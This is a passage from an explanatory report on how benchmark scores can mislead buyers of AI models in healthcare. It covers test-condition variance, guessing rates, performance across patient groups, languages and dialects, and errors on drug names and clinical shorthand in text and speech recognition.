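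None of the three studies compared its predictions with results in actual use, such as how often clinicians had to correct a summary. Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that their data consists mainly of short tasks with clear answers, which they marked right or wrong. A discharge summary is harder to mark this way because it can be accurate about nine medicines and wrong about the tenth.

### How test conditions change a score

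Test conditions can change a score by as much as the gap between two candidate models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that repeating a test with identical prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points, because a model's output varies from run to run. Using different testing software can change it by more than 5 points. Kearns cites studies in which scores changed drastically when researchers reworded questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems.

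Reasoning effort, meaning how much a model works through a problem before it answers, can also affect performance, as can access to tools. For example, Park and colleagues had their models do the same prediction task under several conditions. The table gives the average errors on results from 2023 and 2024, so lower is better.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 14.7 | 19.6 |
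| With little or no reasoning | 15.0 | 22.9 |
| With reasoning and a search tool for research papers | 14.0 | 20.8 |

Reducing reasoning hardly affected GPT-5 but made Qwen3-32B noticeably worse. The search tool helped GPT-5, which used it about three times per prediction, and hurt Qwen3-32B. A developer therefore can't correct for a different setup by adjusting every model's score by the same number of points.

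Some published scores measure a model together with a particular tool. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores of 67 for GPT-6 Astra and 70 for Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's, Claude Code. A developer who plans to use either model with other software can't tell from these scores how much of the 3-point gap would remain.

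Train-test overlap can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions were in model A's training data, and model A answers 95% of those correctly and 70% of the rest, for a total of 75%. Model B has seen none of the questions and scores 73%. Model A has the higher score, but model B would do better on new questions. Developers can't correct for this, since none of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed the overlap.

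Private tests reduce the problem. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), 60% of its Intelligence Index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. However, outsiders can't read all the questions to judge whether they measure what they are supposed to. Scores from different versions of the index also aren't comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in early September and 57 in late October, after Artificial Analysis replaced several tests.

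### How an overall rank can hide guessing

The Intelligence Index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. One of them, AA-Omniscience, measures how many factual questions a model answers correctly and what the firm calls its hallucination rate. To calculate this rate, the firm takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and finds the percentage that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

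In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Yet at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's late-October post on Gemini 4 Carbon gave the guessing rates for the other three models in the table.

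| Model | Intelligence Index | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

The top three models are within 3 points of one another on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate is more than five times Gemini 4 Carbon's. The index barely reflects this because avoiding wrong guesses counts for only 5% of the total. If that part of the score is 100 minus the guess rate, it adds about 2 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's total and about 5 to Gemini 4 Argon's, so a difference of 55 percentage points in guess rate changes the index by less than 3 points.

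The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how much it knows as well as on its guess rate. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 30, giving about 18 wrong answers. Another answers only 40 correctly but guesses on 4% of the other 60, giving about 2 wrong answers and leaving about 58 questions unanswered. The first might suit a quiz app, while the second would be safer where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

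For the discharge-summary company, the guess rate is probably more relevant than the overall rank. If a note says that a blood thinner dose was lowered but omits the new dose, the model should point out the gap, not fill it with a plausible number. But AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, whereas a summary should draw only on the note. A model that guesses on factual questions may still avoid guessing when it summarizes a document. The company could test this by including notes with missing doses in its own trial and counting how often each model makes one up.

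## Performance on subpopulations that an average score hides

An overall score can also hide poor performance for some of the people a product serves. Suppose 5% of test cases come from one subpopulation, and the model gets 92% of all cases right. It could be right 93% of the time for everyone else and only 73% of the time for that group, because 0.95 × 93 + 0.05 × 73 = 92. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they asked for results by group so that buyers could see such differences.

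### How little an average guarantees

Let *A* be the model's average accuracy, *p* the group's share of the test cases, *G* the accuracy for the group and *R* the accuracy for everyone else. Then

*A* = *pG* + (1 − *p*)*R*

For a given average, *G* is lowest when the model makes all its mistakes within the group, so that *R* is 1. Solving for *G* then gives the lower bound:

*G* ≥ 1 − (1 − *A*) / *p*

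If average accuracy is 92% and a group makes up 5% of the test cases, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.08 / 0.05, or −0.6. Accuracy can't be negative, so the group's accuracy could be as low as zero. The model could get every case in the group wrong and still average 92% if it got about 97% of the other cases right. The same is true for any group whose share of the test is no larger than the overall error rate.

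| Group's share of the test | Lowest possible accuracy if the average is 92% | If it is 97% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 20% | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a test of discharge summaries finds that 97% are complete, and a fifth of the summaries are in Spanish. If all the incomplete summaries are in Spanish, only 85% of the Spanish ones are complete. If summaries for Spanish-speaking heart patients make up 2% of the test, every one of them could be incomplete. This lower limit depends on the group's share of the test, not its share of the company's patients, so an English-only test sets no lower limit for Spanish.

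These are worst cases, and few models make all their mistakes in one group, but the bound helps developers decide when to ask for separate results. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) apply it to Lunit Insight CXR, which reads chest X-rays. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, averaged 84% in the studies they collected. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. Strictly, *p* should be women's share of the patients with the disease, because sensitivity is calculated only from those patients. If that share were 30%, the minimum would drop to 47%.

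### Sepsis alerts and speech recognition

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a single-purpose model that predicts sepsis. Its information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that researchers at the university tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

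The subpopulation here was one hospital's patients, not a demographic group, and much of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and removed scores from patients whom clinicians had already begun to treat. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was less meaningful to hospitals and patients. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so another hospital could not have relied on either side's figure.

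Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, after each system had tuned it on its own past patients. AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Epic's own figures for the second version were 0.83 to 0.86. They also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that followed each group's underlying rate of sepsis. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

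Even the new figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't make a reliable prediction in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. An alert threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases. A hospital with a slow laboratory should therefore expect the model to perform worse than its AUC suggests.

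Speech recognition error rates can differ by the speaker's race. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate (the number of words a system replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and every system had a large gap.

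The averages for the two groups also hid variation within each group. The error rate was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women. If a transcript with an error rate above 50% is useless, then 23% of the recordings of Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% for white speakers. In Rochester, New York, the median error rate for Black speakers was 20%, close to the figures for white speakers in California. The Rochester speakers used fewer features of African American English, so dialect probably accounts for part of the racial gap.

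### How newer speech models compare

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight speech models, five of them built on general language models. It used Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset in which Americans read the same set of sentences aloud, and Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The table gives the word error rates for four of the models, with accent results from Common Voice and the rest from Fair-Speech.

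| Model | All speakers | Black | White | Aged 18–22 | Aged 46–65 | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 11.5% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.8% | 10.2% | 9.4% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.7% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 7.8% |

The gap in error rates between Black and white speakers shrank from about 8 points in Whisper-small to less than 1 point in Whisper-large-v3, which is small enough to be due to chance. The error rates are also much lower than in 2020, but the speakers in 2020 were talking freely in interviews, which is harder to transcribe than reading aloud.

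A model with a smaller gap in error rates between groups can still make more errors for the group that does worse. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes fewer errors for Black speakers than Whisper-large-v3 does, although Qwen's racial gap is seven times as wide. A developer should compare the models' error rates for each group before comparing the gaps.

A model with a better average can still do worse for some groups. Whisper-large-v3 has a lower overall error rate than Whisper-small but does worse on Indian accents. About half its errors on those recordings were words that nobody had said, including a phrase it repeated many times. The effect of age also depends on the model. Speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper-large-v3 and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The reported age groups stop at 65, so a company that wants to transcribe elderly patients would need to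 run its own test.

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 1.6% on LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark of read English. Its error rate for Black speakers on Fair-Speech was more than five times as high. LibriSpeech has no demographic labels, so a maker that reports only this benchmark can't break the result down by group.

### Language models in different languages

Makers of language models sometimes publish results by language. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports scores for GPT-4o and earlier models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, translated into five African languages. OpenAI used about 520 questions in most of the languages.

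| Model | English | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 83.5% | 27.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 86.5% | 71.4% | 65.8% |

A new model does not necessarily narrow the gap between English and every other language. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the gap between English and Swahili shrank from 18 points to 6, but the gap between English and Yoruba grew from 53 points to 58. GPT-4o then halved the Yoruba gap to 29 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 6.1% in Amharic is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so the model may often have failed to produce a usable answer.

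Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page covers current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. It gives each model's scores on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages, as percentages of that model's English score. In an earlier version of the page, which used a different translated test, five models scored between 46.1% and 78.9% of their English scores in Yoruba, and between 80.1% and 96.7% in Hindi.

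Such percentages understate the difference in errors. Suppose a model scores 90% in English. If its Hindi score is 96.7% of its English score, it gets 87% in Hindi and makes 13 errors per 100 questions instead of 10, or 30% more. In Yoruba, at 78.9% of the English score, it makes 29 errors, almost three times as many as in English. A developer needs the English score to calculate these error rates.

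Even a full table of results by language may not cover the combination of language and task that a product needs. According to the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic tested the model on both multilingual and healthcare tasks, but good averages on both would not rule out poor results on healthcare tasks in Spanish. For less common languages, the developer may have no results to consult. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reported that a large gap in capability and safety remained for many languages outside a small dominant group.

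### Language models and English dialects

A model's score for English is an average over dialects. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, each written in both standard American English and African American English. Both versions of a problem pose the same task, so a gap in accuracy can't be explained by one set having harder problems. The table gives average accuracy when the models reasoned step by step.

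| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 13% |

All eight models did worse in African American English than in standard English, with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a smaller gap in points than either Llama model but a larger proportional increase in errors, because it made so few in standard English. A developer can use the gap in points to see how many more users will get a wrong answer, and the proportional increase to see how unevenly the remaining errors fall.

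This gap would barely change the overall average. If 5% of a product's users wrote in African American English, GPT-5.5's average would drop from 91.1% to about 90.9%. Rerunning a benchmark can change a score by more than that.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports larger drops in accuracy for smaller and older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2B. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points in Singaporean and African American English. This method exaggerates the effect of dialect because a model gets some multiple-choice questions right by luck and would probably miss some of them after any rewording. The study also found lower average accuracy on the full sets of questions, which is better evidence of an effect.

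A model can recognise a dialect and still give worse answers in it. Yang could tell from the internal activity of nine models, with at least 99% accuracy, which of the two dialects a question was in, yet several of those models gave worse answers in African American English. Some researchers, however, think that models fail because they don't recognise the dialect. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify English dialects, and argues that a model can't reliably understand users if it can't tell Canadian from Nigerian or Philippine English.

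### What medical documents disclose about groups

Most published tests by patient group concern single-purpose medical software. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 11 studies of AI for heart disease, nine of which found significant differences by race or ethnicity. In one case, sensitivity differed by 13 points between Black and white patients.

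A hospital could rarely have learned of such a gap from a device's documents. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the public summaries for 691 US devices. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the package inserts of 20 Japanese products. Walston and colleagues also reviewed published studies of commercial radiology software.

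| Review | Documents | Describe the people in the test | Give results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 US devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023 | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 US devices authorised in 2024 | Sex 43.5%; race or ethnicity 15.5% | Not counted |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 Japanese radiology products | None in full | None by age, sex or ethnicity; 3 by equipment maker |
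| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies of 252 radiology products | 72% | 15% |

The 95.5% of US devices without demographic data may work equally well for every group, but a buyer can't check. Describing the people in a test is also much less informative than giving each group's results. If a summary says 10% of the patients were Black, a buyer knows that the test included Black patients, but their results could still be much worse than the average.

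Reporting has improved in the US. Among the devices that Lin and colleagues dated, 2.5% of those from before 2021 had results by group, compared with 19.3% of later ones. Almarie and colleagues found that 15.5% of device summaries for 2024 gave the race or ethnicity of the people tested, up from 3.6% in an earlier review they cite. However, Walston and colleagues found no evidence that more recent studies of radiology software were more likely to give results by group, and no clear difference between studies that the manufacturer sponsored and those it didn't.

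Of the 67 radiology studies that reported results by age, 27 left out how many patients were in each age group, so readers can't judge how reliable those results are. Only nine of the 545 studies reported any results by race or ethnicity.

### Why the gaps arise

A shortage of training examples is the most obvious cause. Koenecke and colleagues found that the speech systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words used by each group, Black and white speakers. The gap in error rates was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases. They concluded that the problem lay in how the systems processed the sound of the speech, and recommended training them on more African American English.

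More standard English may be a poor substitute for training text in African American English. Yang measured how training on a given text would change a model's weights. The changes from a problem in standard English and the same problem in African American English were less similar than the changes from two unrelated documents in standard English. To test whether this gap came from how words are split into tokens, Yang also had the models read text one character at a time. The gap widened in five of nine models and narrowed in four, so a developer probably can't fix it by changing how the text is split.

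Groups can also differ in the quality of their inputs. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the most even results across accents on clean recordings. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, its error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. People who call from a busy ward or a shared home could get worse results than developers would expect from a test on clean recordings. Medical images vary with the equipment. One of the Japanese products detected 61.4% of abnormalities on Konica X-rays and 67.3% on Fujifilm ones, but the test had only 88 patients with abnormalities, so the difference may be due to chance.

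The third cause is that a label can mean different things for different groups. A label is the recorded answer that a model learns from and that testers score it against, so this problem affects the test as well as the model and is harder to detect. For example, the care-management algorithm that California's letter described used the cost of past care as a label for illness, which understated how ill Black patients were.

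The second Epic study has a similar weakness. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If clinicians overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the study would have counted those patients as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to flag them would not have counted as an error. The comparison by race and sex could therefore have missed a real gap. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic also trained the new version on the same definition, known as Sepsis-3. This probably helps to explain why Epic's own figures are so close to the outside results.

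### Small samples, private data and general models

Makers can fairly object that results for small groups are unreliable. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study would need at least 139 people of each sex with tuberculosis to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points. They add that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small for a comparison by sex. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a maker compares 20 groups with the average at the usual 5% significance threshold, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one gap where none exists, assuming the comparisons are independent.

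A small sample can still expose a large gap. If a model is right in 35 of 50 cases from a group, its true accuracy for that group is probably between 56% and 81%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that an overall average of 92% does not apply to the group. Makers can publish such intervals, as Mitchell and colleagues urged. They can also include more people from a small group in the test than its share of the population would suggest, or give the model the same questions in two languages or dialects, as Yang did, so that differences between the questions don't add noise to the comparison.

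Privacy is a more serious obstacle for some traits, because health records and ethnicity are sensitive and some laws restrict who can collect or share them. Kikuchi and colleagues write that Japan's laws on personal information and medical data create opportunities and challenges for testing medical AI. Testing does not always require a central collection of records. The four health systems that tested Epic's second version each analysed their own patients and pooled only the results. The speakers in Common Voice and Fair-Speech reported their own traits, although volunteers may not be typical of a product's users.

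Privacy can't explain most of the missing results. In the radiology review, 392 studies described their patients by age, sex or race, but only 77 gave results for the same groups. The researchers in most of the other 315 presumably had the data they needed, though some may have had too few patients. A manufacturer can also report results by scanner brand without collecting more personal information, but only three of the 20 Japanese products had such results.

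A general model has no fixed list of groups to test, so it makes sense for the maker and the developer to divide the work of measuring performance by group. The maker could report results for the groups that many customers share, such as speakers of major languages and dialects. It could also publish the model's answer to each test question, labeled by the question's language, subject and source. A developer could then select the questions most like those its own users ask and calculate the model's score on that subset. If there were only a dozen such questions, the developer would at least know that the published average is weak evidence of how well the model works for those users.

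## Performance on specialised terminology

A model can work equally well for every group of patients and still make errors on the words that matter most. Suppose speech recognition software makes 30 errors in transcribing 1,000 words of a doctor's dictation, a word error rate of 3%. If 15 of those errors fall on the 50 drug names, the error rate is 30% for drug names and 1.6% for the other 950 words. Another system might make 40 errors, for an overall rate of 4%, but only 5 on drug names, for a rate of 10%. A hospital would probably be better off with the second system, but would pick the first if it compared only the overall rates.

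### Why specialised terms cause errors

The simplest cause of poor performance on specialised terms is that they are rare in the text a model learns from. Public text can contain very little of the shorthand that clinicians use. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) compared a large set of hospital discharge notes with Dolma, a public collection of training text. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in the notes, but only about 12 Dolma documents use it in that sense. Across 100 jargon terms, frequency in the notes was almost unrelated to frequency in Dolma, with a rank correlation of 0.15.

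Some abbreviations have several meanings. In Dolma, 92% of the sampled documents that used "BM" for bone marrow were research papers, while 56% of those that used it for breast milk came from patient forums. In a discharge note, "d/c" can mean "discharge" or "discontinue". "D/c on metoprolol" means the patient should keep taking the drug, while "d/c metoprolol" means the patient should stop. Words can also mean different things in different professions. To a ward clerk, "discharge" means a patient's departure from hospital, to a nurse it means fluid from a wound, and to a lawyer it means release from a debt.

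One drug can have a generic name, such as sertraline, and one or more brand names, such as Zoloft. Local codes are harder still, because a hospital's own name for a ward or test may not appear on the public web. In that case, the model can only infer the meaning from context unless the developer supplies it.

How a model splits text into tokens may also affect its performance on specialised terms. Developers usually build the tokeniser by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Common words become one token, while a rare drug name may take four or five. The extra tokens raise the cost and take up more of the maximum input. Splitting can also hide a word's spelling, which matters when the task is to catch misspelled names.

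There is less evidence that splitting a term makes a model misunderstand it. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between how models split drug names and how much they relied on the names' endings. Processing individual characters doesn't always help a model detect misspellings, either. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, a specialised model that used individual characters scored 0.831 on a measure that combines missed and false detections, slightly below the 0.855 of a similar model that didn't. GPT-4o scored 0.721.

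### Changing one term and nothing else

*The Dialect Tax* compared two versions of each question. A paired substitution test does the same but replaces only one term with an equivalent. The rest of the question and the answer stay the same, so a consistent loss of accuracy must come from the wording.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, applied this test to two sets of medical exam questions. They matched brand and generic drug names using a US government drug vocabulary, then used software to replace the names in the questions. Two physicians removed questions in which the new name was inaccurate or ambiguous, which left 726.

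Accuracy fell by 4% on average when brand names of drugs replaced generic ones. Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. Commercial models scored higher and lost less accuracy. Failure to recognise the names can't explain most of the drop, since the larger models matched brand and generic names correctly more than 97% of the time when asked directly. They did not always apply that match when answering a longer question.

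Gallifant and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised exam questions. They found that 99% of MedQA test questions overlapped with the Dolma training dataset, compared with 34% for MedMCQA. But accuracy fell more on MedMCQA. One possible reason is that a model can still answer a memorised question correctly when the drug name changes, in which case train-test overlap would hide sensitivity to wording. The evidence for this is thin. The only model they tested that was trained solely on Dolma showed no drop on MedQA, but it scored just 31% there, so it had little accuracy to lose.

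A developer who runs such a test should count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right. Suppose a model gets 8 of 100 questions right only with the generic name and 2 right only with the brand name, for a net loss of 6 points. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. With 400 questions, the same net loss from a 32 to 8 split would occur less than 0.1% of the time. Running the original version twice would show how many answers change when the wording stays the same.

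When a test replaces a specialised term with a synonym, the two must mean the same thing, and software can't be trusted to ensure this. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) used automatically chosen synonyms, and gives the example of replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. If a model's answer changes after that swap, the fault may lie in the test.

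Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, were more careful. They had a language model reword each of 200 medical questions in ten ways, such as by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three other models checked that each reworded question and its original implied each other, and 1,776 of the 2,000 rewordings passed. After further checks by two language models and a clinician, 1,761 remained.

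The surrounding text can also reveal the answer. Jia and colleagues describe an older abbreviation test in which a note mentions an "enterocutaneous fistula" and later an "EC fistula", so the model doesn't need to know the abbreviation. For coding tasks, *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) replaces everyday terms with obscure technical ones and runs each task with and without a descriptive function name, because the name alone may show what the code should do.

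### Drug names in newer models

The 2024 drop is a poor guide to how a late-2026 model handles brand names. The same researchers soon found a less consistent effect in *Reliability of large language model knowledge* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on cancer drugs. The choice of name made little difference when the models judged whether a symptom was a side effect of treatment. It also made no significant difference when they identified drug interactions, but that result is uninformative. Accuracy was below 26% on four-option questions, about what guessing would achieve, so a brand name could hardly have lowered it.

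Many drug names end in a standard part that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillins. Mo and colleagues attached real endings to invented beginnings to make names such as "dimicillin", then asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, what each drug was. One of the four possible answers was that the drug didn't exist. Models often chose the definition that fitted the ending, and the larger ones, including the Gemini models, did so more than the small ones.

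To measure how much models rely on the ending of a real drug's name, the researchers replaced the beginning, the ending or both with nonsense. Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the ending is real and 0.1 when the whole name is nonsense. The ending alone then accounts for (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of the effect of the real name.

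This calculation needs access to a model's probabilities, so it was applied only to small open models. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (Ai2, 2026) summarises the results for Ai2's own model, Olmo 3. For 51% to 59% of the 653 drugs, depending on the type of question, the real name had little more effect than a nonsense one. For another 12% to 18%, the ending accounted for most of the name's effect. An ending can indicate the class correctly and still lead to mistakes about the particular drug, as when Olmo 3 attributed naphazoline's mechanism of action to antazoline.

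None of these newer tests repeats the 2024 brand-name swap on a current leading model, so they can't show how much that gap has changed. It is probably smaller, because the commercial models of 2024 already lost less than the open ones. But newer models still make individual errors. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 wrongly said that the US register of approved drugs does not list Prednisone Intensol as a brand of prednisone.

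Models also change drug names in their answers. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that among answers mentioning sertraline, 16.5% of those to clinicians used the name Zoloft, alone or alongside the generic name, compared with 35.3% of those to patients. The discharge-summary company therefore can't check for omissions by searching each summary for the exact name in the note. It should also decide whether summaries must give both names, because a patient who has a box of each may not realise they contain the same drug.

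A language model that marks answers can accept different names for one drug but may miss other equivalent terms. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini usually agreed with doctors but sometimes marked a supported statement as unsupported because the source used a different clinical term. Automatic marking is also unreliable outside English. Katzy, Huang and colleagues had people examine 12,500 model-written code comments in five languages for *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026). Language errors were up to 15.1 times as common in other languages as in English, and none of the automatic scoring methods detected errors reliably. A term-level score is therefore more convincing if experts have checked a sample of the marking.

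### Abbreviations in clinical notes

Jia and colleagues built a test called MedLingo from 100 pieces of jargon taken from hospital notes. Each question gives a model very little context and asks what the term stands for. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96% right, compared with 83% for Llama 3.3 70B and 64% for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the models tested, only Claude correctly explained "AVSS".

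A good score on medical questions doesn't guarantee a good score on shorthand. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% and 66% on the two sets of questions that Alkaeed and colleagues used, before any rewording, and 64% on MedLingo. The MedLingo score isn't directly comparable with the other two because only those came from multiple-choice questions. But exam questions are usually written in full sentences, so a model can do well on them without understanding the shorthand in a real note.

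The leading models of late 2026 very likely do better on common abbreviations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the discharge-summary company would still need to know which ones its candidate model gets wrong. MedLingo gives every term equal weight, although "PRN" ("as needed") appears in the notes about 97 times as often as "AVSS". The company could weight each abbreviation by how often it appears in its own notes, and report separately those that could change a medication instruction, such as "d/c".

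### Medical words in speech

Some discharge notes are dictated, so speech recognition errors can enter a note before a language model summarises it. In *MedWER*, Behling (2026) measured errors on medical terms using a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The software removes every word that isn't on the list from both the correct transcript and the speech recognition system's transcript, then calculates the error rate on what remains. It treats a phrase as one term, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" counts as entirely wrong, although half the words are right.

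The table gives error rates on Eka, a set of recordings with Indian medical vocabulary, and PriMock57, a set of mock consultations with a family doctor.

| Speech model | Eka, all words | Eka, medical terms | PriMock57, all words | PriMock57, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Moonshine base, compressed | 24.1% | 34.4% | 22.7% | 26.9% |
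| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

The general models did worse on medical terms than on all words, by 8 to 10 points on Eka and 4 to 5 on PriMock57. On conversation, MedASR, which Google designed for medical dictation, had a far higher overall error rate than the other models but about the same error rate as they did on medical terms. A developer who needed only the drug names might reject MedASR based on its overall error rate, even though many of those errors wouldn't affect the product.

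Compressing Moonshine to use less memory raised its overall error rate on Eka by 1.8 points and its medical error rate by 3.8 points. A developer who runs a compressed version of a model should test that version, since scores for the full version may not apply.

The choice of medical term list affects the measured error rate. The fixed list has few laboratory terms and includes ordinary words such as "water". When Behling instead had a language-processing model pick out the medical terms, MedASR's error rate on Eka rose from 18.6% to 28.5%, though the ranking of the four systems stayed the same. Developers therefore can't compare term-level error rates from two makers unless both used the same list.

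Developers also need to know whether the error rate for specialised terms counts terms the system invented. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), on speech recognition in Hausa, uses a rate that counts only missed terms, so a system could add a drug that nobody mentioned without raising its error rate.

Appen's *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* (2026) tests seven current commercial systems on 1,413 real dictations, most of them recorded over the telephone. The systems correctly transcribed between 66.7% and 83.4% of the clinical terms. Amazon Transcribe Medical came sixth overall but was best at medications, with 83.0%. Appen doesn't give overall word error rates for comparison. It also sells medical speech data, so it benefits if the results look worrying. Some of the misses may come from the reference notes, because human scribes can correct or rephrase what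 a doctor said.

The individual errors are more useful than the ranking. Two systems transcribed Toradol, an anti-inflammatory, as tramadol, an opioid. All seven wrote "hypernatremia" (too much sodium in the blood) for "hyponatremia" (too little). A poor recording may partly explain an error that all seven share, but many other errors came from only one system. A summary that accurately reflects such a transcript could still name the wrong drug.

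Better general accuracy doesn't always improve accuracy on specialised terms. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) tested software for breast cancer meetings and found that changes which improved overall transcription did not consistently preserve more of the clinical terms.

### What documentation could warn of

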